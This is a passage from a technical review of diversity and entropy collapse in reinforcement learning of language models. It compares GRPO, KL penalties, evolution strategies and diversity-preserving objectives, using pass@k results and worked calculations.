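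The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. In a model trained only on maths, Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two was −0.89 on programming problems, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on the five maths benchmarks. Entropy alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the model was getting better at a particular task.

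Measuring only accuracy can also miss some of the harm. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to its right and wrong answers. Training with GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident, but its confidence was a less reliable sign that it was right. Pushing entropy lower made this problem worse, while an entropy bonus reduced it.

### Which entropy disappears

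Yu and colleagues compared GRPO with five other methods, including Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods that kept the most entropy were not consistently the most accurate. With the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy but ended with some of the lowest entropy. Under GTPO, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet accuracy on a benchmark of 500 maths problems was 61.0% and 71.0%, slightly below GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%.

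The exact rankings are not very reliable, because Yu and colleagues trained each model only once. Their averages also give equal weight to two competitions with only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises a competition score by 3.3 percentage points. Still, the rankings are evidence against the idea that more entropy is always better.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that average token entropy mixes different kinds of uncertainty. It combines the averages for right and wrong answers, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose token entropy averages 0.2 in right answers and 0.4 in wrong ones. If the share of right answers rises from 30% to 70%, overall entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26, even if neither kind of answer has become less varied. In the study, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 final models. The difference remained when the researchers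 compared answers to the same questions, although it was not statistically clear for the two GTPO models.

However, some useful variety does disappear. Yu and colleagues used another model to sort valid solutions by their main approach, then calculated the effective number of approaches before and after training. Every training method reduced this number, but the trained models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of it, far more than the fall in token entropy might suggest. GTPO kept the least at both sizes.

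### Too much entropy

A policy can also become too random to learn efficiently. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the looser upper clipping limit. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and unstable, and accuracy stopped improving. The tokens at uncertain positions also became more formulaic. Early in training they included "wait" and "perhaps", but later they were mostly words such as "so" and "let". The high entropy therefore didn't mean the model was exploring more alternatives.

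The looser limit was still better than the default. Raising ε_high from 0.20 to 0.26 improved accuracy on one competition from 32.3% to 40.6%. But a setting that prevents collapse can also raise entropy too far. Cui and colleagues had a similar problem with their entropy bonus, which did little at a strength of 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01.

Wu and colleagues traced most of the early surge in entropy to worse-than-average answers, and changed how GRPO decides what counts as average. In one version, only right answers affect the update if the model solves a problem at most 60% of the time, and only wrong answers do if it solves the problem more often. This stops the many wrong answers on hard problems from raising entropy and the many right answers on easy problems from lowering it. The change stabilized entropy, and accuracy kept improving past the earlier plateau.

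### Strategy collapse

A model could keep its overall entropy and still lose whole ways of solving problems. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group answers into strategies by how they respond to training. For each pair of answers to a question, they estimate how much training on one would raise the probability of the other. Two answers belong to the same strategy if training on either raises the other's probability and both respond in nearly the same way to training on any other answer in the set. Strictly, any other answer that meets these conditions with one of them must also meet them with the other. These groups roughly match what people would call methods. On maths problems, answers that used the same method affected each other much more strongly than answers that used different methods.

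Huang and colleagues prove that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy. The theorem assumes large training and test sets from the same source and test accuracy that stays strictly between 0% and 100%. It also assumes a tiny learning rate η and answers that are many tokens long but much shorter than 1/η tokens. Under these conditions, the concentration holds with high probability after a short initial period and for up to 1/η steps.

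A second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy. If a test has N questions with at least m strategies each, a model with accuracy P needs at least on the order of m × N^P strategies in total, with a small correction if answers to different questions can coincide. Huang and colleagues argue that training eventually reduces the number of strategies below this minimum, and accuracy collapses.

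It isn't clear that the two theorems conflict in this way. With 500 questions, four strategies per question and 60% accuracy, the formula gives about 170 strategies, up to a constant factor. A model that kept one strategy for each question would still have 500. If each of those strategies were reliable, the model could still answer every question correctly without any alternatives. The first theorem gives good reason to think that strategies disappear, but the argument that losing them leads to failure is less convincing.

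A third theorem covers the KL penalty and a similar penalty. Under either one, the optimal policy still puts almost all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty's strength. For example, if two strategies start out equally likely and one leads by five times the strength of a KL penalty, the optimal policy chooses the better one with 99.3% probability. The theorem doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards. For those, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the original ratio of their probabilities.

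Huang and colleagues trained models with five recipes (GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with each of two penalties). Under all five, accuracy on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, first improved and later dropped abruptly. It had also become harder to elicit different methods from the models by prompting for them.

The loss of strategies may not be the only cause of such drops. In Yu and colleagues' study, the larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. In Cui and colleagues' runs, accuracy mostly levelled off rather than dropping abruptly.

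In Mesh Learning, the remedy Huang and colleagues propose, another language model first suggests four methods for each training problem. The model being trained practises all four, and a penalty discourages any method from growing faster than the others. One model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best of the five recipes. Across four benchmarks, the gains were 2.1 to 13.4 percentage points for this model and 1.6 to 3.4 for another. The AIME gain, the largest, is less certain because it comes from four attempts at each of 30 problems. Adding the suggested methods to the ordinary recipes brought little or no improvement, so the balancing penalty seems to be what helps. Huang and colleagues don't expect the loss of strategies to cause a collapse on one of the benchmarks, because its questions offer four answer choices, which violates an assumption of the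 second theorem.

### Collapse as a default

Applied Compute, an AI company, reports that most modern recipes for reinforcement learning of language models include neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. We should expect entropy to collapse under such recipes with the usual clipping limits. But the collapse results from these settings, since a looser upper clipping limit, an adaptive entropy bonus or restrictions on a few tokens can each keep entropy up.

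No single setting works for every training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run in which Clip-Cov improved results early on, before answer length collapsed. In other runs, low entropy came with better results. The paper recommends reading entropy alongside accuracy on held-out problems, which seems right because the two are only loosely connected.

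## What a narrowed model can and cannot solve

Accuracy on held-out problems can also mislead if the model gets only one attempt at each. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on an easy problem from 50% to 95% but lowers it on a hard one from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) rises from 26% to nearly 48%.

With 256 attempts at each problem, the model will almost certainly solve the easy problem at least once, both before and after training. Training lowers its chance of solving the hard problem at least once from 99.4% (1 − 0.98^256) to 22.6% (1 − 0.999^256). The table gives the average over the two problems.

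| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 47.6% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 50.8% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 53.1% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61.3% |

The untrained model does better when both models get four or more attempts. The trained model can still solve the hard problem, but it needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of success, compared with 114 before training. Whether it counts as unable to solve the problem therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

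Researchers call this pattern pass@k inversion. It matters most when a program can check the answers, because one right answer among hundreds is then enough. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, which required searching many candidate proofs. Someone who asks a question only once is better off with the trained model.

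### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in models trained with RLVR on maths, programming and questions about images, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models usually solved more when given tens or hundreds.

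| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. On new problems, the last 300 training steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 percentage points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

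Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in maths because the checker tests only the final answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model and the trained model each had 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

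The inversion doesn't always happen. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the new olympiad problems, and all six did on an easier benchmark.

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that current RLVR doesn't give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base model at both small and large k. The base model could evidently learn more, but RLVR trains a model only on answers it already produces.

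Reduced randomness explains only part of the gap in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could change them.

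### Practising what the model can already solve

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. They blame the fall on overtraining, meaning further training on problems the model can already solve within the permitted number of attempts.

A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. At k = 256, this multiplier is 256 for a problem the model never solves, about 20 for one it solves 1% of the time, and 0.0005 for one it solves 5% of the time. Training usually samples only 8 or 16 answers per problem. If one of eight is right, the simplest estimate of p is 1/8, so the estimated pass@256 differs from 1 only in the fifteenth decimal place.

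That estimate is rough because a single success may be luck. Even allowing for this, Yuan and colleagues calculate that the expected benefit from a problem with none right among the eight answers is about 32 times that from a problem with one right answer. Most updates therefore barely improve pass@256.

A 7-billion-parameter maths model was trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

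Overtraining explains why pass@256 stops rising but not why it falls, because extra training on a problem the model already solves shouldn't make that problem unsolvable. The training must make the model worse at other problems, probably because the same parameters produce all the answers.

To find out which updates lower pass@256, Yuan and colleagues trained separate models, each on problems with a particular number of right answers out of eight. Training only on problems with no right answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more right answers tended to lower pass@256 more.

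This is good evidence that the choice of problems matters, but weaker evidence that the model learned new ways to reason. When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, training has no right answer to reward. These groups would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, so Yuan and colleagues used a fixed penalty for wrong answers. The penalty only moves probability away from the sampled wrong answers, and some of that probability may reach right ones.

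*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more direct test. If training has extended what a model can do, the trained model should be able to solve problems that the base model failed to solve in the same large number of attempts.

Yuan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 976 held-out problems, with 256 attempts at each. The base model failed every attempt at 265 of them. After ordinary training, the model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it failed every attempt at 152 of the other 711. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. But if training had changed nothing, we would expect about as many gains as losses. Counting only problems with at least five right answers in one evaluation and none in the other leaves 3 gains and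 32 losses. The losses are clearly real, but this run is weak evidence that the model gained new abilities.

Their own training method gives most weight to problems where few or none of the model's answers are right. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, with some loss in pass@1. On one olympiad benchmark, for example, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Each figure comes from a single run.

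### Right answers that training never samples

Problems that a model rarely solves are most at risk. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the right answers to these problems can disappear before training has sampled them. If the right answers have a total probability of 1%, a training group of eight samples misses them all 92.3% of the time, although 256 attempts would find at least one 92.4% of the time.

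GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is wrong, but updates from other problems still change the shared parameters. If those updates make the rare right answer less likely, training becomes even less likely to sample it and reverse the change.

Zhou also reports experiments that fit this explanation. However, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and one of the GRPO runs are identical to those in Yue and colleagues' paper, so counting them as independent evidence seems unwise.

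The reward itself doesn't discourage rare right answers. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^β, where β is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If β is 5, the probability of a right answer should rise from 1% to 60%. Training can miss this optimum because it uses small samples.

Sampling can also make one of several equally rewarded answers dominate, as in the experiment with three correct tokens. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) tested whether answers that become rare recover. They ran 900 simulations of two equally rewarded kinds of correct answer, varying the group size, penalty and starting shares. In 832 simulations, one kind became so rare that a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. The rare kind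 recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those 832 simulations.

Losing one kind of solution doesn't have to reduce pass@k, because the other kind still solves the problem. When Li and colleagues trained two small language models with GRPO, average pass@8 on six maths benchmarks rose slightly, from 44.2% to 45.4% for one model and from 59.9% to 60.2% for the other.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

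A model might stop producing a solution because it can't complete the solution or because it never begins it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these possibilities using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, a solution that starts with "4 ×" can continue as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5.

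Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and measured what share of the puzzles' solutions the model found in 320 attempts per puzzle.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The base model rarely used the required answer format, which probably explains much of the early rise. The final model still beat the base model at 256 attempts, so this isn't an example of a base model overtaking a trained one. But the final model did much worse at 256 attempts than the version at step 50, and it found fewer solutions to the puzzles that both versions could solve.

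Zhou and Li then gave the final model only the opening of a solution, such as "4 ×". For openings the model seldom chose, this raised its rate of finding a solution that began that way from 1.8% to 21.2%. The version from step 50 reached 11.3% with the same help. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

Blending some of the final model's later layers with those from step 50 reversed some of the loss. It increased the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. That would undo only a small part of the 67% fall since step 50, and it requires a saved copy of the step-50 model. Asking for a different method didn't help, and a higher temperature lowered pass@1.

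### The same reward with a different algorithm

Evolution strategies offer another way to train a model on the same reward. At each step, the program makes N copies of the model, adds small random noise to the parameters of each, and scores the copies on training problems. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that worked well:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ z_i ε_i

Here ε_i is the noise in copy i, z_i is that copy's reward relative to the other copies, and α sets the step size. GRPO instead uses gradients to make individual well-rewarded answers more likely.

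Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, using the same reward and about the same amount of computation. In the easier setting, they trained three models on grade-school maths and tested each on six tasks. In the harder setting, they trained one model on more difficult maths and tested it on four maths benchmarks. The table gives the averages, with evolution strategies abbreviated as ES.

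| Model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion (harder setting) | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

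In the easier setting, GRPO scored below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, while evolution strategies did so in 5. Averaged over the three models, evolution strategies raised pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, although pass@1 fell slightly for the largest model. In the harder setting, GRPO's averages were above the base model's on all three measures.

Two of the six tasks in the easier setting are multiple choice, which makes pass@k hard to interpret. GPQA, for example, offers four options, so random guessing would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. None of the models did that well. A fall in pass@16 on these tasks may mean only that the model changes its answer less often. Without the multiple-choice tasks, GRPO fell below the base model in 10 of 12 comparisons and evolution strategies in 5 of 12. Some of the differences are only a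 few tenths of a percentage point.

Evolution strategies also raised pass@1 less than GRPO did, so they might preserve coverage only because they teach the model less. Hayes and colleagues provide some evidence against this. On three maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with evolution strategies solved 84 problems that its base model had failed, and failed 24 that the base model had solved. For a model trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 52 and 106. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because they used another team's published model for reinforcement learning. They also work at a lab that develops evolution strategies.

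They also tested majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers as the model's answer and so needs no checker to pick one. On two of the three benchmarks, the model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than its base model. On more than a quarter of the problems it no longer solved, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so further attempts would rarely help.

### Objective or algorithm?

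Rewarding individual correct answers doesn't require a model to lose coverage. A model that solved every problem on every attempt would score 100% on both pass@1 and pass@256. In the example with the easy and hard problems, keeping the hard problem's success rate at 2% would have raised the final pass@1 from 47.6% to 48.5%. But this incentive is small compared with the 22.5 points gained from the easy problem, and an algorithm that learns from a few samples can easily miss it.

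The results from evolution strategies support the view that the algorithm matters, because the reward contained no bonus for variety. But they don't isolate the algorithm completely, because evolution strategies have a slightly different objective. Evolution strategies maximize the average reward of noisy copies of the model rather than the reward of the model itself. This favours parameters that still work after small changes.

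Combining the two methods gave mixed results. In the harder setting, Ba and colleagues used evolution strategies for half the training and GRPO for the other half. Pass@1 was 52.3%, close to GRPO's 52.9%, and pass@32 was 79.2%, higher than with either method alone. In the easier setting, the same sequence left average pass@32 below the base model's for all three models.

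## Objectives that ask for a spread of answers

Evolution strategies and GRPO train on nearly the same reward, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of the algorithm. We can also keep the algorithm fixed and change the objective. If strong optimization alone makes policies collapse, a new objective shouldn't help for long. But if the collapse comes from what the objective rewards, a policy strongly optimized for a different objective could still give many answers.

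### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength b, training maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − b Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so R(y) − b ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes's rule, with the reference policy as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends that reading, and argues that standard reinforcement learning is a flawed objective for language models because it leads to collapse.

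The formula also solves the replicator equation, with the reference policy as the starting shares and 1/b as the time. A KL penalty therefore has the same effect as stopping selection at a fixed time, and a weaker penalty stops it later.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other. At b = 0.1, the higher-reward answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other under the best policy, and the effective number of answers is 1.79. At b = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and the effective number is barely above one. Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy at any b.

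### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that the optimal policy is itself collapsed under common settings. At b = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 10^43 to 1 in favor of the higher-reward answer. Better training would bring the policy closer to that optimum.

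A moderate penalty can preserve variety if the better answer is also the rarer one. In one example, two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.75, and the better answer is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference policy. The best policy makes them equally likely when the penalty's weight, b, is about 0.13. A stronger penalty favours the more common answer, and a weaker one favours the better answer.

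GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about equal rewards is less convincing as an account of lost diversity. If two correct answers earn the same reward and one is 15 times as likely as the other under the reference policy, it is also 15 times as likely under the best policy. They count this as collapse because they call a policy diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, but the policy was already that narrow before training.

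They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had produced more often before training. The formula predicts that the original ratio survives, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, and something in the training process must have contributed.

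Their remedy, called MARA, changes the target by adjusting the rewards. Among the sampled answers that score above a threshold, it takes the one with the highest reference probability, z, as an anchor. Every good answer y then earns

R(z) + b ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

This bonus exactly cancels the differences in probability that the reference policy assigns to the good answers, so the best policy gives them all the same probability. The bonus can be small. For an answer 15 times rarer than the anchor, it is 0.027 at b = 0.01.

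With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The results on open-ended chat prompts were less clear. MARA with the usual KL penalty averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25.

Some researchers instead reverse the KL penalty, using Σ π_ref(y) ln[π_ref(y)/π(y)]. This "forward" penalty becomes infinite if the policy drops an answer that the reference policy gives, so it has a reputation for preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then b π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where b is the strength of the penalty and Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. They conclude that the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength and the scale of the rewards.

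That understates the difference when the penalty is weak. For the two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.1, the forward penalty gives odds of about 20 to 1 at b = 0.01 and 200 to 1 at b = 0.001. One answer still dominates, but the other remains common enough to sample. But the extra variety may not improve accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the usual direction worked better for maths on a small model, probably because the forward version kept entropy higher than was useful.

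### When every correct answer scores the same

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward gives every policy that is always right the same score, however varied its answers. Even a very weak KL penalty breaks this tie. As the penalty's weight b approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers removed. If the only three right answers have reference probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, their probabilities become 20%, 44% and 36%, an effective number of 2.86 answers. With a weak penalty, the best policy is therefore narrow when good answers differ slightly in reward, but varied when they tie.

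Training may not reach that varied policy. Dymetman tested this on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as right if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are right. The policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token couldn't depend directly on the first. Gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at b = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at b = 0.1.

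Dymetman attributes the collapse to this restriction on the policy. The restriction explains why the policy can't keep all nine right sequences. But a policy that always copies the previous token is always right, and it can keep 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions. It can also stay closer to the reference policy than one that writes only 000, so it scores higher on the penalized objective. With a very weak penalty, the last step of the collapse, from three sequences to one, must come from the training process.

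Another of Dymetman's tests supports this. Without the restriction, gradient ascent from the reference policy still collapsed when the penalty was weak, but starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues describe in Theorem 3.1 how common answers gain from being sampled more often. To correct for this, they propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its frequency in the group of samples. If one right answer appears twelve times among sixteen samples and another appears four times, their rewards change from 1 to 1.33 and 4. A minimum value for the frequency keeps very rare answers from causing huge updates.

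In the simple softmax model, the log-ratio of two answers then follows

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) Σ r_k

The second term pulls the probabilities of equally rewarded answers back toward each other. The policy settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so if there are only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, their probabilities are about 53% and 47%.

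Sinha and colleagues describe this as a corrected objective. Taken literally, the new objective, Σ p_i (r_i/p_i), is the sum of all rewards, which is the same for every policy that gives each answer some probability. The method works because the update treats the divisor p_i as a constant, so it follows the gradient of Σ r_i ln p_i. Maximizing this sum favors a spread of answers, because ln p_i falls without limit as a rewarded answer's probability approaches zero.

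They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, such as finding the causal graphs that fit some observations. The table shows the share of valid answers that a 4-billion-parameter model recovered after training, averaged over five runs. FlowRL is another method meant to preserve variety.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
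| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but they depend on the settings. The result for causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency. With four samples per group, the model recovered 17.6%, barely more than with GRPO.

Their results on designing drug-like molecules are harder to trust. In 5,000 evaluations on one task, a standard method called REINVENT found about one good molecule, while theirs found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found its first 100 good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The set-ups must have differed in some important way, so the comparison may greatly exaggerate the benefit.

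### Equal shares for correct answers

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* adds a term for the spread among correct answers. Let Z be the total probability of a correct answer, q the distribution among the correct answers, and u an equal split between them. The method, UCPO, maximizes

ln Z − τ KL(u‖q)

where KL(u‖q) is the sum of u ln(u/q) over the correct answers, and τ sets the strength of the term. In practice, UCPO gives the correct answers the same total reinforcement as GRPO but directs more of it to the less likely ones. If a group contains two correct answers, one three times as likely as the other, then with τ = 0.5 they receive 37.5% and 62.5% of the reinforcement.

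The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1: GRPO | UCPO | Pass@64: GRPO | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 improved for all three models, at a noticeable cost in pass@1 only for the smallest.

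The paper also claims, incorrectly, that a weak enough entropy bonus has the same optimum, with no probability on wrong answers. An entropy bonus of strength b acts like a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so each wrong answer keeps exp(−1/b) times the probability of a right one. At b = 0.1, that ratio is about 1/22,000, but if there are a million wrong answers for every right one, the wrong ones together take 98% of the probability. Measuring the spread only among correct answers, as UCPO does, avoids this problem.

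### Matching a target distribution

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are also trained to make each result's probability proportional to its reward. They build an object step by step and represent probability as a flow. The flow into each unfinished object must equal the flow out of it, and the total flow into each finished object must equal its reward. In Sinha and colleagues' grid, where 35 paths lead to one endpoint and 7 to the other, a GFlowNet would reach each endpoint equally often because the two groups of paths would have the same total flow.

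FlowRL adapts this idea to language models, but it did no better than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it did worse than GRPO on maths, averaging 40.2% accuracy against 42.5%. Both comparisons come from teams proposing rival methods, but they suggest that a varied target is not enough if training doesn't reach it.

Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, assigns each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward and α controls how evenly the shares are spread. The policy's share for each answer is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between the target and policy shares to the GRPO loss.

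They tested DMPO on hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each answer against the solution from a conventional algorithm. DMPO raised the average score from 40.1% to 43.9% on problems described in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems that included images. Average accuracy on maths rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. Training only to match the target, without the GRPO loss, gave a score of 38.5% on the problems with images, about the same as GRPO alone.

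These scores are weak evidence that DMPO preserved variety, because they measure the quality of the answers and DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's. Li and colleagues also claim that perfect matching would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α). This doesn't follow, because averaging log-probabilities over tokens hides huge differences in the probability of whole answers. Suppose two 400-token answers have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5. DMPO would assign them shares of 55% and 45%, although the policy is more than 10^34 times as likely to produce the first.

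### Variety among poor answers

Sampling in proportion to reward can waste most of the samples on poor answers. If two answers each have a reward of 1 and a thousand others each have a reward of 0.01, the rewards add up to 12, and the poor answers account for 10 of that. They would therefore be sampled about 83% of the time, and the average reward would be only 0.175.

The result also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the differences between answers unchanged, but it would raise the poor answers' share to 99.6%. The same change would not affect the best policy under a KL penalty.

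A KL penalty handles this example much better. With equal reference probabilities and b = 0.1, the poor answers together get about 2.4% of the probability, and the two good ones remain equally likely. MARA's threshold would also protect the two good answers without promoting the poor ones. Proportional sampling avoids the problem when rewards are right-or-wrong, because wrong answers earn nothing and every right answer gets an equal share.

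### Does a penalty only delay collapse?

Sinha and colleagues argue that regularization only delays collapse, so diversity still disappears if training continues. For a fixed KL penalty, this is wrong in principle. With two answers, exact gradient ascent on the penalized objective gives

d/dt ln(p_1/p_2) = 2 p_1 p_2 [r_1 − r_2 − b(ln(p_1/p_2) − ln(π_ref,1/π_ref,2))]

The log-ratio stops changing when it has moved (r_1 − r_2)/b away from its reference value. If the rewards are equal, the ratio is pulled back towards its reference value whenever it drifts, however long training lasts.

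*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the best policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. This is also too strong, because nobody would ever see an answer with a probability of one in 10^43.

The pull back towards a rare answer can also be very weak. When one of the two answers has a 0.1% probability, the factor 2 p_1 p_2 is about 250 times smaller than when they are equally likely. A small group of samples may not include the rare answer. This may explain why a policy can remain collapsed even when the best policy gives varied answers.

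Sinha and colleagues' experiments show that regularization can fail to preserve diversity in practice. Their HypoSpace runs all included a KL penalty, yet GRPO still recovered few of the valid answers. On the grid, the policy collapsed despite an entropy bonus. A policy spread evenly over all 42 rewarded paths would have reached the endpoint with 7 paths one time in six. The final policy was therefore narrower than the objective would require, but even the optimal policy would have favoured one endpoint, because the bonus rewards variety among paths rather than endpoints.

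### Which differences count

Strong optimization can preserve variety when the best policy for an objective is a spread of answers, because better optimization then brings the policy closer to that spread. But someone has to decide what counts as a different answer.

Inverse probability scaling works on HypoSpace because a program can check whether two answers describe the same causal graph. In ordinary text, nearly every solution is worded differently. If the method treated each wording as a separate answer, each would have a frequency of 1 in 16, and dividing by that frequency would no longer favour rare ideas.

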